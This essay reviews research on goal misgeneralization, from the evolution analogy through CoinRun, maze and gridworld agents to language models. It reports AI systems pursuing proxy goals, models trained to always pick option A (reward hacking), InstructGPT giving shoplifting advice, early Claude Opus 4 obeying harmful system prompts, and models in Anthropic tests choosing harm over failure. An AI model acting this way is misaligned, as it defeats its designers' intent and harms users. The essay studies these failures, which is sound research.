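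The best reply on the biology came from a commenter who agreed that "fitness is the objective" is sloppy shorthand but pointed out that cause and effect run differently for the moth breeder and the birds. A breeder can pick a color on a whim, and fitness follows from the choice. In the wild, a color is favored because it helps moths survive and reproduce, and which color does so depends on the surroundings. Survival and reproduction are therefore closer to the real target than any color is. The commenter compared this to AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, whose winning tactics change as its opponents improve while the goal of winning stays the same. Sotala answered that AlphaGo's training consistently shaped it toward winning, whereas the toxin-making bacteria face selection first for a trait and then against it. But a Go tactic can also go from winning to losing, so the bacteria don't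 seem to invalidate the comparison. Survival and reproduction can thus still serve as the scoring function in the DeepMind definition, even if they are less precisely defined than a programmed reward rule.

Gwern disputed the point about infanticide, arguing that pregnancy is dangerous and physically taxing, so killing a newborn is a terrible substitute for not conceiving. He said this is why contraception has had such large effects wherever people have obtained it. Sotala replied to the sperm-bank argument that the ancestral environment had no sperm banks, so it is enough to say that evolution never selected for using them. That explanation is correct, but it has the same form as Langosco and colleagues' explanation of why the coin agent's goal misgeneralized, which is that the agent never saw a coin in the middle of a level in training.

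Sotala separated two arguments. He did not object to the weaker one, that drives persist after their effects on fitness have changed, so training an AI system on a goal in one context gives no particular reason to expect the same goal in a very different one. He rejected the stronger one, that human behavior is now so far from its original purpose that we should expect an AI system to end up unrecognizably far from its own. The first commenter answered that only the weaker argument is needed. It is also enough for both 2022 definitions, since neither specifies how far the new goal must be from the old. The size of the divergence, and with it the severity claim, remains in dispute.

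Another commenter extended Sotala's point to machines. In some reinforcement learning methods, reward multiplies the size of each adjustment to the network, so it can be described as a measure of update strength instead of a target. The commenter applied this to a maze experiment by Langosco and colleagues, in which an agent learned to reach cheese that was always in the upper right corner and kept going to that corner after they moved the cheese. Judged by the actions that training had reinforced, the agent behaved very consistently. If this description means that humans are not an example of goal misgeneralization, then the maze agent is not one either. The maze experiment differs, however, in that the experimenters intended the agent to reach the cheese, and it failed to do so.

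## What did the experiments with game-playing agents find?

Langosco and colleagues showed agents competently pursuing the wrong goal in four games: CoinRun, two mazes, and a game of keys and chests. They adapted all four from Procgen, a suite of arcade-style games with program-generated levels, so an agent can't do well by memorizing a few layouts. Unless they note otherwise, each agent trained on 100,000 levels for 200 million time steps, which took about 30 hours on one graphics processor. The agents received only the screen image as input and had no memory of earlier frames.

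The researchers then altered the levels and watched where the agent went. No agent had trained on altered levels before its test, except in runs where the researchers mixed some into the training set. The behavior was consistent when they repeated the training with different random seeds, the numbers that determine a network's starting state.

### CoinRun

In the altered CoinRun levels, the coin is at a random spot that the agent can reach. An agent that runs to the right will bump into many coins on the way, so the number it collects is a poor measure of how much it ignored them. The natural comparison is with a player that cannot be looking for the coin.

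Langosco and colleagues estimated how often an agent would miss the coin if the coin were invisible to it. Their agent missed the coin slightly less often than that, even when every training level had the coin at the end, so the coin may have had a little influence. The replication in *Goal Misgeneralization* found almost no influence, since the agent earned nearly the same reward whether or not the coin was visible. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) used a script that only moves or jumps to the right. It got the coin in 55.50 percent of levels, while their trained agent got it in 59.13 percent of 50,000 levels. They thought the agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava could plausibly explain the difference.

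This agent's behavior when the coin was out of its way is better evidence of the failure than its score. In one level, it jumped against the right-hand wall indefinitely with the coin in plain view behind it. The score alone can make the failure look fairly mild, because the agent still collected the coin in more than half of the levels.

In the conference version, Langosco and colleagues wrote that the result "demonstrates" that the agent has learned to move right instead of moving to the coin. In the January 2023 version they changed "demonstrates" to "suggests", which fits their caveat that other goals, such as heading for a tall wall that faces left, might explain the same behavior.

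They also trained agents with the coin placed randomly in some levels. Doing this in just 2 percent of the levels, or about 2,000 out of 100,000, greatly reduced the failure, and doing it in more levels reduced it further.

The DeepMind team trained with a different algorithm, a network that had memory, and about 100 million levels, a thousand times as many as Langosco and colleagues used. On average over ten seeds, their agents still ran to the end of the level when the coin had always been there in training, so more levels of the same kind did not help. But agents that trained with the coin anywhere in the rightmost 20 percent of the level later found it wherever it was, even though they had never seen it in the left or middle part. Training did not have to cover the situations the agents would face later, as long as it separated the coin from the end wall.

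Armstrong and colleagues, most of whom worked outside academia on a commercial method for this problem, raised the success rate to 71.70 percent without giving the agent any reward in the altered levels. Their method collected images from 50 altered levels and produced two candidate goals that both fitted the original training. A person then chose one, and the agent trained a little more on it. When no person chose and the agent pursued the average of the two goals, it got the coin in 65.42 percent of levels. The method is proprietary, and it had access to the altered levels before the test, which the original agent did not.

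### Cheese in a corner

The first maze experiment, in which the agent kept going to the upper right corner after the cheese had moved, implemented an idea of Hubinger's. Langosco and colleagues also placed the cheese at random within a region around that corner during training, and gradually enlarged the region. The agents did better on fully random mazes as it grew, but they kept relying on location until the region was quite large. The researchers found this somewhat surprising, because an agent that went to the corner would by then sometimes miss the reward. CoinRun agents had needed much less variety in training to learn to seek the coin.

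### Color against shape

In the other maze, the agent was trained to reach a yellow diagonal line that appeared in random places, so it could not rely on position. In the test, the maze contained a yellow gem and a red line. Excluding cases where the route to the gem ran through the line, the agent went to the gem, which matched the training object in color but not in shape, 89 percent of the time (n=102).

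Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained more than 1,000 agents on a simplified version of the maze and traced their apparent preference for color over shape to how they detect the goal. An image reaches the network as three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue. Yellow combines red and green, so a yellow line appears in both of those grids, and an agent can learn to find it in either. An agent that uses only the green grid can't detect a pure red line, so it goes to the yellow gem.

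If so, an agent that relies on the green grid should behave differently when choosing between a yellow gem and a green line, because the line would look just like the training object in that grid. In that test, many agents went for the line and others still went for the gem. The agents differed only in their random seed. Some appeared to go by shape and others by color, but much of the difference, though not all, came from which grid an agent happened to rely on. Agents' choices between red and green lines predicted only about 56 percent of the variation in how often they chose the yellow gem over the red line.

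Ramanauskas and Şimşek also found a problem with the original images. The game shrinks each image to 64 by 64 pixels before the agent sees it, which made the line disappear about half of the time and the gem only about a fifth of the time. In some of the original tests, the agent may have gone to the gem because it couldn't see the line. The 89 percent figure is accurate for those agents, but it is a poor measure of any general preference for color.

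Brown and Young (2026) found the opposite preference in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*. They trained agents to reach objects that varied in color and shape, then let the agents choose between pairs of objects, including some with colors and shapes the agents had never seen. Shape usually influenced the choice more than color did, which is consistent with earlier work on this type of image-processing network. The cross was the most influential shape, and black was the least influential feature.

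They also tested whether the choices were coherent enough for talk of goals to make sense. They gave each object a score s for each agent and assumed that the probability of choosing object A over object B depends only on the difference between their scores:

$$P(A \text{ over } B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(s_A-s_B)}}$$

The researchers fitted scores to three quarters of the pairs. For 89.73 percent of the remaining pairs, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often. Training did not require this consistency, because each of these agents had only one object to find at a time. The result supports describing an agent by its behavioral objective, at least in small mazes.

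Many of the agents had a second round of training with a new target. Afterwards, they were still attracted to features of the old target, even ones the new target lacked. When the two targets shared a feature, reversing the order of the rounds could change the agents' final preferences considerably.

The conflicting results on color and shape complicate the claim that learners pick up simpler proxies. Which feature is simpler depends on the network and the kind of image it receives, and this is hard to tell before training. If researchers call a feature simple only after the network has come to rely on it, the claim predicts nothing. Brown and Young made some progress on this by estimating how readily their networks learn each feature. A model they fitted only to agents with one round of training predicted the preferences of agents with two. However, they used one type of network, one training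 algorithm and a single seed for each agent, and the 2023 results show that the seed alone can change what an agent pursues.

### Keys and chests

In this game a mouse collects keys and uses them to open chests. Each chest takes one key, and only opening a chest earns reward. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so the number of keys limited the reward, and test levels had twice as many keys as chests. The agent routinely collected all the keys before it opened the remaining chests, although the extra keys were useless and collecting them delayed the reward. Occasionally it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the pictures of keys it already held, which the game displays in the top right corner.

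Langosco and colleagues credit the game to Matthew Barnett, who proposed it in 2019 as a minimal way to produce a mesa-optimizer for study, a few days after Hubinger had suggested producing one. Barnett drew a comparison with evolution, citing the craving for food, as the 2021 draft of the ICML paper later did. But he presented the comparison as a bonus of the scheme, so the game does not seem to have been modeled on evolution.

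The comparison with human evolution came before the experiment, so the game's resemblance to the human example is not an independent discovery. Barnett described a situation in which an agent would be expected to overvalue something that used to be scarce, and Langosco and colleagues built it. The design did not guarantee the result, since the agent might have learned to collect only as many keys as it needed.

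Barnett had predicted that the agent would spend all its time on keys and earn nothing, but it did go on to open chests. Its reward was much lower in the test levels than in training, though some of that drop would be expected of any agent where chests are scarcer. Keys and chests is still a useful case because the agent overvalued a means to the reward, whereas the CoinRun agent almost completely ignored the reward's source.

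### What the agent's two parts learned

The networks in these games have two outputs. The actor chooses the next move, and the critic estimates how much reward will follow from the current situation. During training, the algorithm makes moves more likely if they turn out better than the critic estimated and less likely if they turn out worse. The critic has no effect on the agent's moves after training.

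Langosco and colleagues calculated how sensitive the CoinRun critic's estimate was to each pixel of the image. The wall at the end of the level mattered a great deal, while the coin, the enemies and the buzzsaws mattered only occasionally. They cautioned that the resulting maps are hard to interpret and that the coin might still have some importance. But if the critic reflected the agent's goal, that goal would be best described as "get to the wall".

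To test whether the agent was heading for the end wall or had learned to move right, the researchers made the wall permeable. An agent heading for the wall should stop there, but this one ran through it every time (n=114). The actor had learned to move right, while the critic had learned to value being at the wall, although they trained on the same levels and rewards and shared image-processing layers.

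An observer who inspected only the critic would therefore have predicted the wrong behavior. The experiment also makes it harder to say that the CoinRun agent has a goal in the sense that a person does. "Move right" describes what the actor does, but no single part of the network seems to both represent that goal and use it to evaluate situations.

### A check on the definition

Langosco and colleagues checked their formal definition on a 20-by-20 grid. The definition combines a low test score with a comparison of the agent and device explanations. The researchers constructed four kinds of route, instead of using trained networks, to imitate the cases the definition should separate. The familiar goal square stayed the same throughout.

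| Case | Location of the true goal | Route |
|---|---|---|
| Normal performance | Familiar square | Shortest path to the familiar square |
| Goal misgeneralization | Random square | Shortest path to the familiar square |
| Capability failure | Familiar square | Random steps, unless the route happens to cross a memorized path to the goal |
| Robust agent | Random square | Shortest path to the true goal |

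In the agent explanation, every accessible square is a possible goal, and all have equal weight. In the device explanation, the possible rules choose a move according to whether an empty cell, a wall, the start or the goal is directly ahead. Both allow for some random moves.

A rough calculation shows why this can work. A walker that chooses among four directions at random has about a one-in-a-million chance of producing a given route of ten steps. The agent explanation requires choosing one goal out of about 400, but that goal then predicts most of the route far better than chance. A rule that reacts only to the next cell can explain a straight walk, but it doesn't easily explain why a walker turns toward a distant square. Direct routes, unlike aimless ones, therefore favor the agent explanation, whether or not the walker is heading for the right square. The score then separates the robust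 agent from the one with the wrong goal.

The check supports using the definition to sort clear cases. It can't confirm that the maze or CoinRun agents meet the definition, because Langosco and colleagues wrote the routes themselves.

### Did the training ever identify the goal?

A natural objection to the CoinRun result is that the agent did nothing wrong, because nothing in its training showed that the goal was the coin rather than the end of the level.

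Langosco and colleagues accept the premise and say this ambiguity is the problem they are studying. They compare it to the known difficulty of inferring people's goals from their behavior, since many different goals can fit the same actions. For the yellow line, they say the agent's goal has misgeneralized "if it is meant to collect lines and not gems".

That reply seems good for CoinRun, because no learning method could have recovered the designers' intended goal from those levels unless it happened to be biased toward that goal. The experiment also showed that the network settled on one of the two goals and pursued it with its skills intact.

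The objection is weaker when training contains evidence against the proxy. The maze agents that kept using location had trained on mazes where the cheese was often away from the exact corner. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) studied such cases more systematically in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*. They remade the cheese maze and the keys-and-chests game in simpler grid worlds, and added a maze in which the cheese usually sits on a dish. They varied the proportion α of training levels in which pursuing the proxy would reduce the agent's reward.

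Their theoretical argument explains why a few such levels may not be enough. Suppose that scores run from 0 to 1. An agent that always pursues the proxy loses nothing in ordinary levels and at most 1 in each of the others, so its average score V falls short of the best possible by at most α:

$$\max_{\pi}V(\pi)-V(\pi_{\text{proxy}})\;\le\;(1-\alpha)\cdot 0+\alpha\cdot 1=\alpha$$

Here π stands for any way of playing. In practice, training ends with an agent within some margin ε of the best. If α is no larger than ε, training could produce the agent that pursues the proxy. If the cheese is away from the corner in one maze out of a hundred, always going to the corner lowers the average reward by at most 0.01. The failure is therefore possible, but whether it happens still depends on inductive bias.

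In the cheese maze and in keys and chests, standard training produced agents with the wrong goal unless at least about 10 percent of levels separated the goal from the proxy. In the maze with the dish, about 1 percent was enough to prevent this. Abdel Sadek and colleagues note that Langosco and colleagues had not tried proportions below 2 percent in CoinRun, so that game may have a threshold too. Agents that trained on only a few of these levels still received correct rewards that distinguished the two goals, but too rarely to change what they learned, so the failure does not require strictly ambiguous rewards.

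Abdel Sadek and colleagues also tested a remedy. They trained agents against a second program that looks for levels with high regret, which is the difference between the best possible score and the agent's score, and presents those levels more often. An agent that ignores the cheese has high regret in mazes where the cheese has moved, so the program selects more of those mazes without anyone having to know the proxy in advance. If both the agent and the program performed perfectly, the method would rule out goal misgeneralization on any mixture of the available levels.

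In practice, the method usually worked better than standard training. All the versions tested solved the cheese maze when only 1 percent of levels had the cheese outside its usual place. The strongest version worked in every game at every nonzero proportion tested, down to one level in 100,000, but it could calculate the best possible score exactly, which designers can seldom do. When the program had to estimate that score from the agent's own best attempts, one version did worse than standard training on keys and chests. Agents rarely did well by chance in levels with few chests, so the program underestimated the best possible score there and did not select those levels often enough.

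The remedy also depends on having levels that reveal the difference, and a correct reward in each. When the training set had no such levels, the program could find them only if it could create them by randomly changing existing ones.

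## What did DeepMind's examples add, including those from language models?

*Goal Misgeneralization*, the DeepMind paper, adds cases in which an agent's own success changes its surroundings, and cases in which the learner is a language model. In the games that Langosco and colleagues adapted, the experimenters created the new situation themselves, by moving the coin or adding keys. Of the DeepMind paper's five main examples, the researchers designed three to fail and came across the other two. They doubt whether one of those two is goal misgeneralization.

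### Agents that change their own world

Monster Gridworld is a game on a 14-by-14 grid. An agent earns a point for each apple it collects and loses one whenever a monster catches it without a shield. Shields earn no points, but when a monster runs into an agent carrying one, the monster and the shield both disappear. The best strategy is to collect shields while monsters remain and apples afterwards.

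The team trained agents on episodes of 25, 100 or 200 steps and tested them all on 200-step episodes. Monsters are almost always present during the first 25 steps, so an agent that always prefers shields does well in a short episode. In testing, agents trained on 25 steps often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields at the expense of apples. They still collected some apples, so their behavior fell between the intended goal and the wrong one. Agents trained on 100 steps had experienced stretches without monsters, and they behaved almost exactly like those trained on 200.

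As with the maze agents that kept relying on location, the feedback here contained evidence against the proxy. Even in short episodes, the agents scored points for eating apples, while collecting shields never earned points. The preference for shields persisted because it lowered their scores so little in 25 steps.

This experiment resembles the human story more closely than CoinRun does in one respect, because nobody altered the grid after training. The agent made shields useless through its own skill at destroying monsters, much as human skill produced cheap food and contraception. The DeepMind paper does not mention this similarity.

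The researchers knew from the start which mechanism they wanted, but they had to adjust the environment to get it. They later recalled that the first agents ran away from the monsters, and that making the monsters faster fixed this. In other versions, the agents never learned to plan a route, perhaps because the apples and shields were so close together that planning brought little benefit.

Tree Gridworld began as the same game for an agent that never stops learning. The team could not find a learning algorithm that worked in that setting (the agent typically didn't even learn to collect shields), so they removed the shields and had the agent chop trees for a point each. The grid has room for ten trees, and the chance r that a new one appears depends on the number n still standing:

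$$r=\max\left(10^{-6},\;0.3\times\frac{\log(1+n)}{\log 11}\right)$$

With nine trees standing, the regrowth rate r is about 29 percent. With one tree it is about 9 percent, and with none it is one in a million. An agent that wants wood over the long run should therefore chop more slowly when trees are scarce.

At first the agent moved at random and rarely chopped anything, so the grid stayed nearly full. During that period, getting better at chopping always brought more reward, so the rewards were equally consistent with chopping sustainably and with chopping as fast as possible. Once the agent became competent, it cut down every tree in most of the team's 256 copies of the grid, and its reward stayed near zero for a long time. Eventually it learned to leave the trees mostly alone when six or fewer remained. When the team set the minimum regrowth rate to zero, the trees never grew back.

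Continued learning therefore corrects a wrong goal only if the damage is reversible. But it is less clear here than in the shields example that the agent had a wrong goal. It had little experience of scarcity, so an equally good explanation is that it didn't yet know how trees regrow. Under DeepMind's definition, whether it had a wrong goal depends partly on whether a little tuning would have been enough to make it chop sustainably. The agent took a long time to learn to do so, though for much of that time it had hardly any trees to learn from.

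### Following the wrong partner

The strongest of the five examples arose unintentionally. Shah and colleagues explain in their article for general readers that it came out of earlier DeepMind work on cultural transmission, in which agents learn by watching others. An agent in a three-dimensional world full of obstacles has to visit five colored spheres in an order that changes between episodes. It gains reward for visiting the correct next sphere and loses reward for visiting a wrong one. In training, a bot that visited the spheres in the right order sometimes accompanied the agent and might vanish partway through. The agent learned to follow the bot and to remember the route after the bot had gone.

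The researchers then paired the agent with a bot that always went to a wrong sphere. The agent followed this bot too, and across 100 trials it scored far worse than a policy of moving at random. Doing nothing would usually have earned 0 or 1. The agent's inputs include its own past rewards, so it could in principle have detected the mistake and started exploring. When the researchers instead flipped the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map, a failure of capability that hurt its score much less.

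This result arose without special effort to produce it, although someone still had to introduce a partner that was always wrong. The training may also have favored the proxy. The network had to learn to predict its partner's location as well as earn reward, which encouraged it to track the partner even though following earned no reward in itself. The videos accompanying *Goal Misgeneralization* support this result better than the gridworld one, because the main videos of this agent were selected at random, while those for Monster Gridworld were cherry-picked, with random ones available separately.

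An appendix to the paper includes some known failures of image classifiers as further cases of goal misgeneralization. One program for classifying skin lesions was more likely to call a lesion malignant if the photograph included a ruler. Another, for detecting pneumonia, was more likely to report the disease in X-rays from hospitals whose patients were sicker. These failures arose in real medical research, but saying that the first program had the "goal" of detecting rulers adds little to saying that it relied on a misleading correlation.

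### The flight-booking sums

Nobody can list all the goals that fit a neural network's training data, but we can list them by hand for the flight-booking assistant, because its goal consists of three weights: c for cost, s for stops and n for flying at night. It scores each flight by the weighted sum of these features and books the one with the highest score. Alice's real weights are −1, −5 and −3, and the assistant's search found 1, −5 and 2.

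Its training data are two lists of three flights. Alice chose the first flight in each.

| List | Cost | Stops | Night | Score with Alice's weights | Score with learned weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (chosen) | 7 | 0 | Yes | −10 | 9 |
| 1 | 4 | 1 | Yes | −12 | 1 |
| 1 | 8 | 1 | No | −13 | 3 |
| 2 (chosen) | 8 | 0 | Yes | −11 | 10 |
| 2 | 5 | 1 | Yes | −13 | 2 |
| 2 | 7 | 1 | No | −12 | 2 |

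Both sets of weights give the chosen flight the top score each time. To see which other weights would do so, compare the chosen flight with each alternative:

$$\begin{aligned}7c+n&\ge 4c+s+n\\ 7c+n&\ge 8c+s\\ 8c+n&\ge 5c+s+n\\ 8c+n&\ge 7c+s\end{aligned}$$

The first and third inequalities both reduce to s ≤ 3c, the second to s ≤ n − c, and the fourth to s ≤ n + c. The upper limits on s are −3, −2 and −4 for Alice's weights, and 3, 1 and 3 for the learned weights. An s of −5, as in Alice's weights, is below all of them. Any sufficiently strong dislike of stops therefore fits the data, whatever weight the assistant has learned for price.

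Suppose Alice has to choose between two non-stop flights, a daytime one that costs 4 and a night one that costs 9. The flights score −4 and −12 under her own weights, but 4 and 11 under the learned weights, so the assistant books the expensive night flight. One more training example could have prevented this. If Alice had once picked the cheaper of two daytime non-stop flights costing 4 and 9, the learned weight on cost, c, would have had to satisfy 4c ≥ 9c, so it could not have been positive.

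The learned weights are no simpler than Alice's and were rewarded no more often in training. The assistant happened to find them first. So the example supports the existence claim but not the mechanism claim.

### Gopher and InstructGPT

The third designed example used Gopher, a DeepMind language model with 280 billion parameters, or adjustable numbers, none of which the team changed. They wrote a prompt containing ten sample dialogues, each about an expression with exactly two unknowns, such as x + y − 3. In each dialogue, a computer asks for the two values and then gives the answer. The team then tested Gopher on expressions with zero to three unknowns, using 100 randomly generated prompts for each case.

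Gopher handled expressions with one unknown and with three, so it had not merely learned to ask two questions. When an expression had no unknowns, it still asked a question. Asked to evaluate 6 + 2, it replied "What's 6?" and, after the user gave the 6, answered 8. The prompt included the rule that the computer gives the value when it knows all the variables. The researchers describe the wrong goal as asking the user at least one question before answering.

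This is a very mild failure, and imitation explains it about as well as a goal does, since the computer's first reply in all ten samples was a question. The researchers had guessed that a model might come to treat gathering information as valuable for its own sake, and their test of this worked immediately. Other attempts failed, including one to see whether a model that summarized news articles would learn to state real-world facts and then invent some when summarizing essays that had none. They recalled that it did sometimes make things up, but its behavior was generally odd and did not look like competent pursuit of a wrong goal, so they left the example out.

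InstructGPT is the doubtful example of goal misgeneralization. OpenAI fine-tuned it on human preferences to be helpful, truthful and harmless. Asked how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught, it gave a paragraph of practical advice. GPT-3, the model it was based on, had responded to the same prompt with a list of similar questions, so the fine-tuning had made the model more helpful with a harmful request. The DeepMind team speculated that the fine-tuning had included few harmful requests. If so, the goal "give an informative answer" would have fitted the training about as well as "give an informative answer unless the request is harmful".

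But OpenAI had told its labelers, the people who compared the model's answers, to put helpfulness ahead of truthfulness and harmlessness. They may therefore have preferred the harmful answer, in which case the feedback was flawed. One of InstructGPT's developers guessed that some labelers favored the harmful answer to such questions and others did not.

The DeepMind researchers suggested testing such cases by asking how the labelers would have reacted if the model had politely declined. If they would have preferred the refusal, the feedback was sound and the model's goal misgeneralized. If they would have preferred the advice, the model was doing what the feedback rewarded, which is specification gaming. The test depends on labels that outsiders rarely see and on answers that the model may never have given in training. The researchers expected both problems to get worse as systems became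 more complicated.

### Language models with correct but ambiguous rewards

Since 2022, researchers have built a much closer language-model equivalent of CoinRun. In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026), Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar turned school-level math problems into multiple-choice questions and trained models by reinforcement learning on 1,266 of them. The correct answer was always option A. As in CoinRun, every reward for a correct answer was deserved, but always picking A earned as much as solving the problems. They then tested the models on 135 new problems with the correct answer in random positions, and compared them with models trained on shuffled answers.

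| Model | Training | Accuracy | Picks A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | Shuffled answers | 67% | 33% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | Answer always A | 26% | 99% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | Shuffled answers | 82% | 26% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | Answer always A | 31% | 94% |

Larger Qwen2.5 models mostly kept solving the problems. This somewhat supports the suggestion in the 2021 draft by Langosco and colleagues that bigger models might be less prone to the failure, but Llama's collapse at 8 billion parameters shows that size isn't the only factor.

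Models that write out their reasoning also provide evidence that game agents cannot. In some wrong answers, the written working reached the correct number, but the model still selected A. For the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, this happened on about 19 percent of items according to an automatic check of the final number, and on about 66 percent according to another language model acting as judge. The exact rate is therefore uncertain, but by either measure the model could still solve the problem in many cases, as DeepMind's definition of goal misgeneralization requires.

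The 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 also picked A on 72 to 80 percent of 50 questions from other subjects, compared with 24 to 32 percent after training with shuffled answers. On a single prompt that offered a harmful option and an honest one, it chose the harmful option 84 percent of the time when that was option A and never when it was option B, so it was choosing by position rather than by harmfulness. Mishra and colleagues then trained the models for 200 more steps with shuffled answers. Some recovered, but two runs of the small Qwen2.5 still picked A on about 84 percent of the questions from other subjects.

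Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, went further by deliberately training competing behaviors into a small model. It learned to answer half of the time as "Alice", who solves questions labeled A and refuses those labeled B, and half of the time as "Bob", who does the reverse. The questions were identical under both labels. They then rewarded correct answers on label A only. Accuracy rose from 40 to 63 percent on label A and fell from 40 percent to zero on label B, because reinforcement had selected the Alice behavior, even though the model could still do the task.

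The mathematics behind the experiment also bears on goals that training cannot tell apart. Treat the model as a mixture of fixed policies, in which policy i has weight $w_i$ and earns average reward $r_i$. Each weight is proportional to the exponential of an adjustable number $\eta_i$, and training by gradient ascent changes that number at the rate

$$\frac{d\eta_i}{dt}=w_i\,(r_i-\bar r),\qquad \bar r=\sum_j w_j r_j$$

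In this idealized model, the weight on any policy that earns less than the best one shrinks toward zero. If two policies tie for the best reward, the one that starts with more weight grows faster, so its lead widens. Training therefore amplifies whatever preference the learner already had. The authors say their construction may not look much like a natural failure, and they offer it as an existence proof.

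In emergent misalignment, fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of bad examples makes it behave badly in general. Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, trained a model on thousands of examples of wrong or unsafe career advice, and about 45 percent of its answers to a broad set of test questions were then misaligned. *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) lists both this and goal misgeneralization as kinds of unintended generalization. Emergent misalignment fits the 2022 definitions poorly, however, because the training data themselves taught the model to give harmful answers, though it is surprising how broadly that behavior spread.

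### Can investigators now settle cases like InstructGPT?

Researchers can trace some behaviors to specific training examples if they have the training data. OLMo 2, an openly released language model, had begun to comply with harmful requests when they came with a formatting instruction, such as a word limit. It had refused the same requests before its preference training, a stage in which a model learns from pairs of answers, one marked as better. In *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, the interpretability company Goodfire measured how the model's internal activity differed between its old and new answers, then ranked about 378,000 training pairs by how closely each matched that difference. In the top-ranked pairs, the answer marked as better complied with a harmful or explicit request and the other refused.

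Removing the top 30,000 pairs and retraining cut the harmful behavior by 63 percent, and swapping their labels cut it by 78 percent. This comes close to carrying out the counterfactual test, because each of those pairs compares a refusal with compliance and is labeled in favor of compliance. The feedback was therefore at fault for much of the behavior. It was also inconsistent, since other pairs favored refusal. InstructGPT's developer had guessed that its labels were inconsistent in the same way.

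A harmless case at OpenAI allowed a similar comparison. Its models had developed a habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins, which OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces to a reward meant to encourage a "Nerdy" personality that users could select. The reward was faulty, because when OpenAI compared outputs for the same task with and without the creatures, the reward was higher for those with them in 76.2 percent of the datasets. But the habit grew by nearly the same proportion in samples without the Nerdy instruction, where OpenAI had never applied the reward. A single behavior can thus involve both bad feedback and unintended generalization, and *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) makes the same point in more general terms. OpenAI thinks that later training on the models' own outputs may have helped the habit spread, in which case some of the apparent generalization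 was ordinary learning from examples.

The closest match to what DeepMind suspected about InstructGPT is a gap in the training of Claude Opus 4, a model from the AI company Anthropic. Early versions would comply with clearly harmful instructions when the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions to the model) asked for it. Anthropic's report on the model, quoted in *Notes on Claude 4 System Card*, says the company had mistakenly omitted the only fine-tuning dataset that included harmful system prompts. Fortune (2025) reported that restoring it largely solved the problem. Much like the missing CoinRun levels with the coin in the middle, the missing data would have distinguished doing what the prompt asks from doing so only when it is harmless.

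Tracing is much less effective for other behaviors. In *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, Rosser and Lee studied seven habits that a later OLMo model showed after fine-tuning, including using bold text, presenting both sides and telling users that their feelings are valid. Removing the 10 percent of examples that seemed most responsible was generally no better than removing 10 percent at random. Removing every bold marker from the data did not make bold text less common in the model's answers. Most of the habits also appeared in a model fine-tuned only on coding problems. Their best guess is that earlier training had already produced these habits as part of an assistant-like character, which fine-tuning brought out. Refusal was the only behavior they could reliably filter, which is encouraging for cases like InstructGPT. They used a smaller-scale version of the training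 with 1 percent of the data, so the full process might behave differently.

Company researchers with full access have also had trouble explaining why models misbehave. In 2025 tests for Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment*, models consistently chose harm over failure in scenarios that left them no acceptable way to achieve their goals. Anthropic later wrote that the cause of such failures in its Claude 4 models was not clear at first. The company considered whether its rewards had accidentally encouraged the behavior, or whether the behavior came from the earlier training on text and later training had failed to discourage it. It came to believe that the text training was largely responsible. That explanation does not fit neatly on either side of the counterfactual test, because it places the source of the behavior before the feedback began. In a 2026 assessment of cybersecurity incidents,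 Anthropic could not identify a single root cause, and its audits before release had not revealed misalignment that severe.

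## Which claims made from evolution can the experiments support?

In the June 2021 forum post announcing their results, Koch, Langosco and their co-authors, who trained the coin agent, hoped to convince the wider machine-learning community of problems that "may already seem obvious" to regular readers of the AI Alignment Forum. They wanted their examples to illustrate misgeneralized goals the way CoastRunners, a boat-racing game, had illustrated badly written rewards. In that game, OpenAI had rewarded an agent for hitting targets along the course, and the agent drove in circles hitting the same targets without finishing the race.

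They were therefore writing for people who doubted the existence claim or had never considered it. Many regular readers of the forum already accepted it, and some also used human evolution to argue for the claims about mechanism, frequency and severity. The experiments support some of these claims far more than others.

### Existence

The experiments are better evidence than human history that training on one objective can produce a system that pursues another. The CoinRun reward is a rule in a program, so what training rewarded is not in dispute, whereas Sotala denies that natural selection had a constant objective. The agent learned by gradient descent, as do the AI systems that people worry about. Other groups have repeated the result with different algorithms and different numbers of levels.

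Humans have an internal planner, which the coin agent may lack. Hubinger and colleagues had used the human example to introduce mesa-optimizers, but neither 2022 paper demonstrates one in a neural network. Langosco and colleagues chose the term "goal misgeneralization", which does not depend on any notion of optimization, though they add that the two problems may become the same under a broad enough definition of mesa-optimization. They also point out that a mesa-optimizer could cause trouble while pursuing exactly the right goal, as a prediction system would if it made self-fulfilling prophecies. Shah and colleagues ask only which goals a system's behavior is consistent with. The experiments therefore give no direct support to arguments that require a system that plans toward its own aims.

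This matters for reading Yudkowsky, who kept relying on evolution after the game results were public. In June 2022 he published *AGI Ruin*, a list of 43 reasons to expect disaster from advanced AI, through the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which he co-founded. In item 16, he argues that even very hard training on an exact loss function (the score that training tries to reduce) does not give a system an explicit representation of that function that it keeps pursuing in new conditions. His evidence is that humans do not explicitly pursue genetic fitness, and he calls this "the only case we know about".

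The phrase makes sense in light of item 15, where Yudkowsky complains about readers who prefer other data points to the one case in which an outer optimization process produced a general intelligence. Without that context it looks wrong, because the coin agent had been public for a year by then. No game agent is generally intelligent, so on his terms none could replace the human example, however clearly it pursued the wrong goal.

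*DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments*, from that August, gives eight team members' anonymous ratings of each item on the list. Item 16 was among those they agreed with most, though one respondent rated it "unclear". This person strongly agreed that nobody gets the right inner goal for free, but found Yudkowsky's wording "more false than not", because training on most loss functions does produce more optimization in the intended direction.

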